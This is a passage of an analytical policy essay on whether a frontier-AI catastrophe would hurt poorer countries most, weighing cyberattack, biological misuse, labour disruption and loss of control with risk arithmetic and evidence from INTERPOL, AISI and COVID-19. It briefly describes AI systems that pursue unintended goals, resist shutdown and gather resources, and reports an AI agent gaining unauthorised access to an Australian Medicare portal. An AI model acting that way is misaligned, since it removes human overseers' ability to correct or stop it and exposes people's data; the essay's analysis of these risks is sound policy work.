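Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge who coordinates a research group called the ILINA Program, co-wrote three papers that supply most of this case. The 2025 paper cites the 2024 paper for its claim that existing weaknesses may make AI risks in Africa more severe, so the two papers do not support that claim independently.

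The earliest of them, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), is about influence rather than vulnerability. Abungu, Malonza and Adan considered it plausible that very advanced AI with goals at odds with human values could cause a global catastrophe. They asked whether countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect the outcome, and concluded that some could. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Companies might train models in data centres in such countries, or hire workers there to rate a model's answers, a common step in training. Local programmers might also adapt an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, into something dangerous. A government can regulate any of these activities on its own territory.

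The same paper draws on diplomatic history. In 2001 developing countries won a declaration at the World Trade Organization confirming that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines. In 2015 India helped secure wording in the Paris climate agreement that rich countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. Developing countries can evidently change international rules, but in both cases they used their influence to gain access or room to grow rather than to tighten limits on a danger. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, warning that governments which come to regard highly capable AI as crucial for development may support looser international rules. Krishnan's later remark about growing rich before growing old comes close to that view.

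In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) address a question that earlier work had left open, which is why India or Kenya should worry about catastrophe at all. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six harms and link most of them to conditions common in poorer countries.

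| Harm | Condition that makes it worse | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher economic conditions | Reliance on cheap labour and exports | Foreign firms automate work they had sent abroad |
| More damaging wars | Frequent armed conflict | More groups obtain autonomous weapons, cyber tools or help with bioweapons |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Weak courts and data protection | Governments watch and censor people cheaply and continuously |
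| Manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | Users follow the advice of a system they treat as a friend |
| Cultural subordination | Training data mostly from the West | Governments and firms adopt systems with Western norms built in |
| Mass death, possibly extinction | None specific to poorer countries | Systems pursue goals that nobody intended |

Surveys find that people in India are optimistic about AI. In the entry on manipulation, Abungu and colleagues treat such trust as a weakness, because trusting users are easier to mislead.

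The argument about response capacity does not fit lasting authoritarian rule. In that argument, the state either suffers a shock or protects people from one. When a government uses AI agents to track its opponents, the state causes the harm, and a more capable state does it more thoroughly. An independent court or a free press protects people in this case. A government could improve its emergency planning, police databases and computing facilities while leaving its critics in greater danger.

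*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability by governments or other bodies. They found some in 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories: government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state bodies.

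These figures support the premise about capacity less than they seem to. The index researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed, for example, the AI policy framework that South Africa published for comment in 2024. More importantly, a ministry can publish an excellent strategy and still have no staff who can respond when a hospital network fails. A country can also have some of the relevant capacity without an AI strategy. Thirty-nine African countries had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, whether or not their officials had written anything about AI safety.

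Segun and colleagues also share part of the critics' complaint. They fear that influential governments will focus on technical safety and neglect the social and economic effects to which African countries are more vulnerable. Their plan includes a human-rights approach, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early-warning system covering at least 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum. The people who make the vulnerability argument therefore want African governments to address frontier risk as well as present harms.

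### Three meanings of "hardest"

The claim that a catastrophe would hit poorer states hardest can mean at least three things, and a country may rank worst on one measure and best on another.

Absolute loss is the total number of deaths or the total amount of money lost, and which countries lose most can depend on which of the two is counted. According to the *INFORM Risk Methodology*, a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, disasters kill, injure and displace people mainly in developing countries, while most of the economic cost falls on industrialised ones. A flood that destroys a car factory may do more financial damage than one that destroys a thousand mud-brick houses, but the second probably leaves more people homeless.

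Loss can also be measured as a share of income or population. Losing a billion dollars would be a national emergency for Malawi but a minor setback for Germany. Recovery time is another measure. If two countries each lose a tenth of their hospital beds, and one reopens them in a month and the other in a year, patients in the slower country go without care for twelve times as long.

The reply assumes that the same event would harm poorer states more. They would plausibly lose a larger share of what they have and take longer to recover, but rich countries would usually lose more money in total because they own more of what an attack could destroy.

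### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity

Disaster planners divide risk into parts, which helps to show where the argument depends on facts about a particular country. INFORM, an index that the European Commission runs with United Nations and humanitarian partners, rates 191 countries on their risk of humanitarian crisis. It has three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning worse conditions:

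- Hazard and exposure: how likely a dangerous event is, and how many people are in its path.
- Vulnerability: how easily the event would hurt those people, given their poverty, health and social position.
- Lack of coping capacity: how far the country falls short in the institutions and infrastructure it needs to prepare, respond and recover.

INFORM's developers multiply the three scores and take the cube root:

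Risk = (hazard and exposure)^1/3 × (vulnerability)^1/3 × (lack of coping capacity)^1/3

In an invented example, a poor country scores 4 for hazard and exposure and 6 and 7 on the other two measures, while a rich country scores 8, 2 and 3. Risk is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which is about 5.5 for the poor country and about 3.6 for the rich one. The poor country has the higher risk even though its hazard and exposure score is half as high.

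Because the dimensions are multiplied, a zero in any of them also makes the whole risk zero, which is less helpful to the argument. Weak institutions make a hazard worse but are not evidence that the hazard exists, so someone who thinks a frontier-AI catastrophe is practically impossible can accept everything Abungu and Segun write about weak institutions and still deny that poorer countries face a serious risk.

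The INFORM Risk index would carry over only partly to AI. *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) found that its scores hold up reasonably well under different weights and methods of averaging, so it seems a fair guide to general weakness. AI is not among its hazards, but the Joint Research Centre's *Incorporating epidemics risk in the INFORM Global Risk Index* proposes that planners can apply the same modular approach to hazards outside the index. They could reuse the scores for vulnerability and coping capacity, but the hazard score for frontier AI would be guesswork, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. Some of the other measures would also fit badly. For example, the number of doctors per person, one of INFORM's indicators, would matter very little if malware shut down a port, though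 it matters a great deal in an epidemic.

A simpler calculation shows what the argument needs. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real country. Suppose the same cyberattack reaches a rich state and a poor one. Exposure is the share of the economy that depends on systems the attack can reach. Each state absorbs part of the damage, for instance by switching to backups, and the rest is its loss:

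Loss = exposure × (1 − share of damage absorbed)

| State | Exposure | Share absorbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state | 0.8 | 70% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Poor state with more online | 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Poor state with less online | 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

With exposure of 0.4, the poor state loses 32 per cent of its economy for as long as the disruption lasts, a third more than the rich state's 24 per cent. With exposure of 0.2, it loses 16 per cent. The two states lose the same share when the poor state's exposure is 0.3 (0.24 divided by 0.8). Below that, the poor state loses a smaller share despite its weaker defences, because so little of its economy depends on the systems under attack.

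The other two meanings of "hardest" can give different answers for the same attack. If the rich economy produces $200 billion a month and the poor one $5 billion, the rich state initially loses $48 billion a month, thirty times the $1.6 billion lost by the poor state with exposure of 0.4. But if engineers can restore 12 per cent of the rich economy each month and 4 per cent of the poor one, the rich state recovers in two months and the poor state in eight. Even with exposure of 0.2, when it loses a smaller share of its economy than the rich state does, the poor state needs four months.

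Poorer states' exposure changes over time, though. A government that puts its clinics, tax office and land registry online may move from 0.2 to 0.4 within a few years, which is much of what ministers mean by digital progress. If the poor state also raised the share it absorbs from 20 to 40 per cent over that period, its loss would be 0.24, the same as the rich state's. The premise that the same event harms poorer states more may therefore be false for a country today but true after it successfully digitises, unless spending on backups and trained staff keeps pace.

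### Deliberate misuse

The vulnerability argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because preparation can limit the damage and costs money. Preparation includes the spare systems and paper procedures that help hospitals through a cyberattack, as well as laboratories that can identify a new disease before it spreads widely.

A cyberattack reaches only connected systems, so a poor country's low exposure may protect it. An engineered disease infects people without internet access as easily as anyone else. If both states in the example had exposure of 0.8, the rich one would lose 0.24 and the poor one 0.64. The case for greater vulnerability is therefore stronger for biological misuse than for cyberattack, although the real gap in capacity would have to be measured.

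Some scholars doubt that armed groups in poorer countries could obtain advanced AI weapons, because these groups lack the expertise and computing power. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign governments already supply weapons to the sides they favour, and they cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates sent drones and other arms to the warring factions in Sudan. Smuggling and falling prices could also give groups access. This reply is convincing for weapons that can be shipped ready-made, but less so for bioweapons, since a group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill even if an AI model supplied the instructions.

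They also doubt that a poorer state can protect itself alone. If a government blocks a dangerous model, people can reach it through a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from. If it tries to slow the model down, it may not know which data centres to target, or may find that they are abroad. This supports the premise about borders and the case for action at the source, but it concerns people inside the country. The victim's own controls on models matter even less in an attack from abroad, because the attacker never has to comply with them.

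### Total loss of control

Loss of control could arise differently, from the way models are trained. Developers reward some outputs and discourage others, but the reward may only roughly match what people want. Human raters also make mistakes and may approve of bad behaviour. Abungu and colleagues describe how a very capable system trained this way could come to pursue goals that nobody intended, and resist being shut down or gather resources to achieve them. They write that, in the worst case, humanity could die out.

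If that happened, every state would lose everything. Backups and trained staff would save nobody, so neither rich nor poor states could absorb any of the damage. The most populous countries would lose the most lives, but every country would lose the same share of its people and none would recover. The third premise depends on a difference between rich and poor states that would no longer exist.

The conclusion can hold without that premise, because a state that would lose everything has reason to want the danger lowered, whether or not its neighbour would lose less. But the claim that poorer states have *most* to lose has to be dropped. Perhaps for this reason, Abungu and colleagues appeal at this point to justice instead of vulnerability. They argue that mass death in developing countries would be particularly unjust if it came from technology that rich countries had built mainly for their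 own benefit. This is a good reason to give poorer countries a say, but it does not show that they would suffer more.

Extinction would be an equal loss for every country, but caution may hold back poorer countries more. If safety work delays a useful diagnostic model by a year, a country with few doctors loses more than a country with many. A finance minister in a poor country could take the risk of extinction seriously and still accept more of it than a rich country would, in exchange for faster growth. Whether that would be wise depends on how large the risk is and how much the delay would reduce it, and the vulnerability argument includes no estimate of either.

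All this concerns total loss of control. If a system escaped human control and damaged some networks before people stopped it, a state's capacity would matter again, much as it does in a cyberattack.

### Slow disruption of work

The clearest way poorer countries could lose more is through changes in the labour market. Many have grown by selling cheap labour, in factories and more recently in call centres and online services. If software does the work for less, foreign firms no longer need to send it there. Abungu and colleagues expect office tasks such as IT support and telemarketing to go first, and manual work to follow if robots improve. Poorer countries' terms of trade would then worsen, meaning the same quantity of exports would pay for fewer imports.

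Segun and colleagues cite an industry association's count of almost two million digital workers in Kenya, and report that outsourcing adds about $200 million to Ghana's economy, which is well under one per cent of its national income. They also cite a World Economic Forum projection that India and sub-Saharan Africa will provide about two-thirds of new workers in the coming years, and note that entry-level jobs seem most open to automation. Some of the pressure comes from African companies. MTN, a telecoms company, has introduced a chatbot for customer queries that has affected the number of its call-centre staff.

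Exposure also varies here. India's smaller share of office jobs, which Krishnan mentioned, may soften the change at first, but rich states have more money for unemployment pay and retraining. *AI and the Global South* (2026), published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, predicts that AI will bring these countries transformative benefits and risks. Its main concerns include the effects on labour and industrial development. The danger to a whole growth strategy is a reasonable worry, but the evidence so far does not establish a trend.

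Even if the worry proves right, work on catastrophic risk would do little about it. A call centre in Nairobi could close because a model does the same work well and cheaply, without anyone misusing the model or losing control of it. Safety testers will pass a model that answers customers accurately. Rich countries would gain from the cheaper service, so their governments have no obvious motive to stop the change at its source. This case strengthens the argument that developing countries should care about frontier AI but weakens the claim that summits on frontier risk were already serving them.

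### Whether anyone lowered the danger

The fourth premise is easiest to examine by adding the chance of an attack to the earlier calculation:

Expected loss = chance of attack × exposure × (1 − share of damage absorbed)

Suppose the chance is 10 per cent a year. The poor state with exposure of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.032, and the rich state 0.024. If testing and safeguards abroad halve the chance, the poor state's expected loss falls by 0.016 and the rich state's by 0.012. The poor state gains more, even if it attended no meetings. If the testing and safeguards leave the chance at 10 per cent, the poor state gains nothing from them, however vulnerable it is.

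Raising the share of damage that the poor state can absorb from 20 to 60 per cent would also halve its expected loss, and the backups and staff this requires would help after a storm or an ordinary crime too. A critic can accept that reducing the risk at its source serves poorer states and still think that money for hospitals' backup systems would serve them better. Those measures would be no help, however, against a total loss of control over AI.

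*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written by the British research institute GovAI before the Bletchley summit, reports an argument for small meetings, which is that only a few countries need to coordinate to reduce the danger because they produce most of the leading technology. Podar argues that leaving developing countries out lets companies exploit places with weaker rules. The 2023 paper by Abungu and colleagues also supports including them, since programmers in India could adapt a published model regardless of what the country that first released it had decided. The small group may be enough while dangerous abilities exist only in a few companies' unreleased models. Once those abilities are in open-weight models, people in developing countries could adapt them too, so "even if they had no hand in it" becomes the weakest part of the premise.

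An agreement to test models protects a hospital in Mombasa only if several other things happen. The testers have to find the dangerous ability, and the developer has to remove it or withhold the model. Any safeguard has to work after release, and no rival can release an equally dangerous model without safeguards. If any of these steps fails, somebody has to help the hospital protect itself, for example by telling it which software to repair, and the hospital needs staff who can repair it. Segun and colleagues found that Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and that no African country had its own institute. The network's warnings therefore had at most one official route into the continent.

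The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is almost no evidence of whether the summits worked. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2 per cent, three years would pass without one about 94 per cent of the time. If the summits had cut that chance to 1 per cent, the figure would be about 97 per cent. Better evidence would be a developer that changed or withheld a model because of a test, or a warning that reached a poorer country in time to be useful. Company pledges such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul count as evidence only to the extent that they led to such actions.

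## What the evidence shows on cyberattack, biological misuse and weak capacity

Whether a catastrophe would hit poorer states hardest is partly an empirical question. Researchers and police have data on how fast cyberattackers' tools are improving, how well prepared the victims are, and how much there is to attack. The evidence on biological misuse is thinner and comes mainly from one large laboratory trial and the record of a natural pandemic.

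### How fast attack capability is rising

The testing institute that Britain set up around the time of the Bletchley summit, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete without help in 80 per cent of attempts. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

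AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, tracks how quickly that length has grown. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. The slower rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the faster one by almost six. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the best models. On every attempt, Mythos Preview finished all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more.

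AISI also tests whether a model that already has initial access to a simulated network can complete an attack. One simulation imitates a company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed the institute's other simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

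The test networks are small and nobody defends them, so AISI does not claim to know how the models would fare against defended systems. This limitation is serious for a London bank with staff watching its network day and night, but it matters less for a district hospital with no security staff, whose network is probably closer to those in the test.

On the other hand, frontier models may add little where attackers can already get in without them. In December 2024 intruders took about 500,000 records from Namibia's national telecoms company, and INTERPOL blames an administrative portal that the company had left open to the public internet. More capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, would mainly increase the number of such victims an attacker can deal with at once. At present a gang is limited by its working hours, and a poor country may escape because richer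 targets take up that time.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written under the mandate governments gave at Bletchley, leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. It points out that defenders in critical sectors need tools of proven quality, but there is no standard way to prove quality, while attackers can use whatever works. A hospital with one computer technician would also struggle to adopt a defensive tool, however good it is.

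### How prepared the victims are

INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* has the fullest recent data on Africa. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries, and 36 responded. About 94 per cent of agencies said they lacked adequate digital forensic tools, which recover evidence from computers and phones, and 78 per cent cited inadequate budgets. Only 17 per cent of countries had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. Two-thirds of agencies said that victims of ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, could not recover what they had lost.

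The police forces reported these shortages themselves, in a project that the British government funds, and a force that hopes for equipment has some reason to stress what it lacks. Police work is also only part of response capacity. A hospital hit by a cyberattack needs backups and engineers to get running again, and detectives may take a year to catch the gang.

INTERPOL's August 2026 claim that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa deserves little trust (INTERPOL, 2026). The figure appears to combine the 47 per cent of survey respondents who had seen criminals use AI "occasionally" with the 8 per cent who had seen it "frequently". That total is the share of respondents who had seen criminals use AI, not the share of crimes that involved it.

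Reported losses rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim hardly changed, at about $5,500. Criminals may have reached more people, or more victims may have come forward. INTERPOL also cites an estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage for 2025, about ten times the reported losses. Much of the crime INTERPOL describes is fraud, which is a present harm.

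A few cases more closely resemble an attack that closes a country's hospitals. In August 2025, ransomware halted cargo clearance at Nigeria's main ports, causing an estimated $18 million in storage fees. The same month, a suspected ransomware attack reached the monitoring systems of Uganda's national power grid, but backup procedures worked and service returned. INTERPOL treats the Ugandan incident as a sign of vulnerability, but it is also evidence that a poor country can prepare successfully.

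The best comparison for the rest of the world is the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, in which ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, scores 194 countries on their laws, technical bodies, strategies, training and cooperation. The average score was 65.7 out of 100, much higher than in the previous edition, but the poorest countries, small islands and landlocked developing states still lagged behind. ITU counted 139 countries with an active team of specialists who help victims contain attacks and repair the damage, and 55 without one.

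Poorer countries can place as high as rich ones in the Global Cybersecurity Index. According to The New Times' *Eight key findings from new Global Cybersecurity Index*, Rwanda, Mauritius, Ghana, Kenya and Tanzania all reached the top tier, alongside Japan. Ecofin Agency's *ITU Names 7 African Nations Among Top Cybersecurity Models* puts Benin, Togo, South Africa and Zambia in the tier below. The trade site TelecomDrive reproduces an ITU statement that describes gaps in skills, staff, equipment and money in every regional group, not only in Africa.

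A high score shows that a government has passed laws and set up bodies, not that they work. Cosmas Zavazava, who directs ITU's development bureau, writes in the foreword to the index that "simply committing to action is not enough". Kenya is in the top tier, yet INTERPOL reports a 327 per cent rise there in 2025 in SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number to empty their mobile wallet.

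The index also goes out of date quickly. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) gives a tentative date of late 2027 for the next edition, about three years after the last. If AISI's 4.7-month trend continued over those three years, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double about eight times. AISI warns against treating the trend as a forecast, but even at half that pace, governments would be planning with old data.

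### Costa Rica in 2022

The clearest example of a cyberattack on a whole middle-income state happened before anyone had capable AI agents. In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, broke into the network of Costa Rica's finance ministry. AdvIntel, an American security company, later reported that the intruders used stolen login details and stole the ministry's data about five days after first getting in. The gang encrypted files and threatened to publish what it had copied.

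The ministry shut down its online tax system and the customs platform that handles the country's imports and exports. Customs officers returned to paper and email, goods waited at the ports, and some public employees received the wrong pay or none. The government eventually counted 27 affected public institutions. Conti asked for $10 million and then $20 million, but the government refused to pay. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president.

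On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs Costa Rica's public hospitals and clinics. Staff switched off the digital patient records to stop the damage from spreading. Doctors worked on paper, often without a patient's history or test results, and the fund rescheduled tens of thousands of appointments. The tax and customs platforms came back online in June, about two months after the first attack, while the health service recovered more gradually.

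There is no reliable total for the cost. A widely repeated estimate of $30 million a day would come to about $1.8 billion over two months, more than 2 per cent of annual national income. That is probably too high, because a container that leaves port three weeks late is not lost trade, and customs worked faster once officers had a manual routine. Even a quarter of that sum would be a heavy loss for a country of five million people.

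Foreign help mattered. Spain supplied protective software, and the United States, Israel and Microsoft sent advice or specialists. The American government offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, and in 2023 it promised Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its defences. But Costa Rica was easier to help because few other countries were in trouble at the time. If AI agents let attackers strike thirty countries in the same month, Spanish and American specialists would be busy defending their own countries and less able to help others.

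Although Ireland is far richer than Costa Rica and has about as many people, its health service also recovered slowly after Conti attacked it in May 2021. The gang handed over the decryption key within a week without payment, but the health service still needed about four months to restore all its servers. Ireland's wealth may have helped in other ways, such as by paying for consultants and spare hospital capacity, and its customs and tax offices stayed open throughout. Still, the two cases contradict the claim that poorer states always take longer to recover, at least for health services.

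Digitisation had also raised Costa Rica's exposure, since customs officers had come to depend on a single platform to clear goods.

### How a state would learn of an intrusion

The Conti gang had to tell its victim about the attack to demand a ransom. An AI agent that enters a system during a task or a test makes no such demand, so the victim may not notice the intrusion.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not receive a report of it until September, even though Australia is a rich country with a well-staffed national cyber agency and close ties to the US government and US technology companies. The delay raises the question of how the governments of countries such as Malawi or Cambodia would learn of a similar incident.

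A government may learn of an intrusion from its own staff, who notice unusual activity in the system's logs, or from the office or company that runs the system. If neither detects it, someone outside has to warn the government, perhaps the developer of the agent or a foreign security team that comes across stolen data.

The first route requires staff to read the logs, and many of the agencies in INTERPOL's survey lack such staff. The second requires a victim who is willing to speak, but 89 per cent of respondents in the same survey called underreporting a pervasive problem. They cited fear for reputations, a lack of forensic skill, and no formal way to report. INTERPOL lists only five African countries that require disclosure within a fixed time: Ghana within 24 hours, and Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa within 72.

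The remaining source of warning is outside the country. A developer can send the same message to Malawi as to Australia at almost no cost, but it has to know whom to contact, and the recipient must be able to act. In the 55 countries without an active incident-response team, a warning might go to a general address at a ministry. A company also has more reason to warn a government promptly if it has customers, offices and regulators in that country, and most AI companies have few of these in poor countries.

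Weak monitoring also distorts the evidence. If intrusions in poorer countries go unnoticed, a count of known incidents will make those countries look safe. INTERPOL suspects that underreporting explains the small number of ransomware cases in Central Africa. Even when someone finds an intrusion, the role of AI may be unclear. Bengio and colleagues note that incident reports rarely allow anyone to say with confidence whether AI assistance explains a change in attacks.

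### Fewer targets and fewer exposed jobs

There is evidence that less digitised economies attract fewer cyberattacks. South Africa, which has about 4 per cent of Africa's people, accounted for 92 per cent of the continent's ransomware detections in 2025, according to data that the security company TrendAI gave INTERPOL. South Africa has a high concentration of data centres, undersea cables and firms that can pay ransoms, which makes it a much more attractive target for gangs than most of its neighbours.

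The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because a security company detects attacks where its customers are. Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, recorded 16,997 detections, almost three times as many as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. Cabo Verde is unlikely to be the more attractive target. The figures support the claim that attackers prefer connected economies, but they can't be used to estimate precisely how much safer less connected economies are.

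This protection is also weakening. ITU's *The ICT Development Index 2026* reports that countries in all regions and income groups have moved closer to affordable connection for everyone.

The use of AI is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. They conclude that risks "may manifest differently across countries and regions". Low adoption protects people from some dangers, such as bad advice from a chatbot or a hospital's reliance on a faulty model, but not from attackers abroad, who can target a victim's network whether or not the victim uses AI.

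The figures on jobs are clearer evidence against the view that poorer countries have the most to lose. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many jobs consist largely of tasks that AI can do. It separated jobs in which AI would probably help the worker, such as surgery, from those in which it might replace the worker, such as telemarketing.

| Country group | Jobs exposed to AI | AI likely to help the worker | AI more likely to replace the worker |
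|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

On these estimates, a worker in a rich country is almost twice as likely to be at risk of replacement as a worker in a poor one. The International Labour Organization, using a different method, finds a wider gap in its 2025 index, with 34 per cent of employment in high-income countries having some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11 per cent in low-income countries. Farm workers and street traders do few tasks that a language model can take over.

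In the same table, about 70 per cent of the exposed jobs in low-income countries are ones that AI might replace, compared with 55 per cent in advanced economies. Poorer countries have fewer jobs exposed to AI, but AI would also make a smaller share of their workers more productive.

Both organisations compared tasks with the abilities of AI systems. Their estimates are not forecasts of unemployment, because a firm may not automate a job if labour is cheap or electricity is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The organisations' estimates also include only existing jobs, so they leave out outsourcing work that a poor country might have attracted later without AI.

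### What novices could do in a laboratory

Written tests suggest that AI might enable biological misuse by giving people dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts at solving problems in virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

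Written tests do not measure whether someone can do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a laboratory near Boston for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants any biology. They worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

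Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to draw any conclusion from. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The details are less reassuring. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the group without it, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those who succeeded with AI also did so about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

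So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but with the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, so it did not test whether AI can help somebody obtain them. Obtaining them could be a further barrier or a further step where AI helps.

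Models have improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial's participants were also novices. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes trained people faster, which a trial of beginners cannot settle. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most untrained people into virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence about a skilled group with a 2026 model.

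The trial bears only on how likely an attack is, not on how well a country would cope with one.

### Outbreak preparedness and the lesson of COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, compiles it with Johns Hopkins University and the research group Economist Impact. In the 2021 edition, the average score was 38.9. The United States scored highest, at 75.9, and Somalia lowest, at 16.0. Thailand, a middle-income country, came fifth, ahead of Britain and Germany.

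COVID-19 cast doubt on the index, because more than a million people died in the United States, which it had ranked first. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, argued that raw death counts had misled critics, because many poorer countries have younger populations and record a smaller share of their deaths. After adjusting for both, they found that countries with higher scores generally had lower excess mortality, though the United States was a marked exception. Preparedness seems to help, but a high score does not guarantee that a government will use the capacity it has.

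The poorest countries did not have the highest death rates in the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Low-income countries had about 9 per cent of the world's people and 4 per cent of these deaths, while lower-middle-income countries, which include India, had roughly 43 per cent of the people and 53 per cent of the deaths. The figures for the poorest countries are uncertain, because many of them keep such poor records that the WHO had to model their deaths. Their young populations protected them from a disease that mainly killed the old, but would not protect them from an engineered disease that killed children or young adults.

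The vaccines support the argument from vulnerability more strongly. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery to Ghana in late February 2021, and supplies stayed short for most of that year. By the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines would have saved 45 per cent more lives in low-income countries if every country had reached COVAX's target of 20 per cent coverage by the end of 2021.

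COVID-19 suggests fairly strongly that when a remedy is scarce, the countries that make it or can pay for it early will use it first, even if other governments have promised to share. There is no obvious reason why an engineered outbreak would be different, and fear might make hoarding worse. But COVID-19 is no guide to how likely such an outbreak is or whom it would kill. A vaccine might also take more than a year to arrive, or never arrive. Without one, rich countries would have less of an advantage, because they would have nothing to hoard.

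Coping with an outbreak also depends on trust, which is hard to buy. Segun and colleagues note that false rumours during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. Today's AI models can already write fluent misinformation in local languages cheaply, and this could have the same effect during an engineered epidemic.

Warnings sometimes travel from poorer countries to richer ones. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant and told the world within days. Southern Africa had laboratories and trained staff in place, partly because of years of work on HIV and tuberculosis. Britain, the European Union and the United States responded by restricting travel from the region, so the countries that had raised the alarm lost tourism and trade. That experience may make health ministries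 hesitate to report the first cases of a more dangerous disease.

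## When wider access raises risk and when it lowers it

Much of what developing countries want from AI doesn't affect frontier risk. Recording farmers speaking Hausa doesn't help hackers, and neither does giving pensioners the right to appeal automated decisions. Testing whether a model can help make bioweapons doesn't make it worse at reading chest X-rays. On such matters, the safety and development agendas compete only for money and ministers' time. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the two even support each other, because spending on safety and security has brought poorer countries development gains from earlier technologies.

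The agendas conflict in substance where a country and an attacker both want to use a very capable model. The conflict is sharpest over whether developers publish a model's parameters or keep the model for selected users. Publishing the parameters gives a criminal gang the same file as a university in Dakar. Limiting the model to selected users shuts out the gang, but may also shut out a hospital that needs the model to defend itself against the gang's attacks.

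### What open-weight models offer poorer countries

Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and pay the developer's prices, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model pays only for computing. The difference matters most where incomes are low. In a study for GovAI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) calculated that a year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries.

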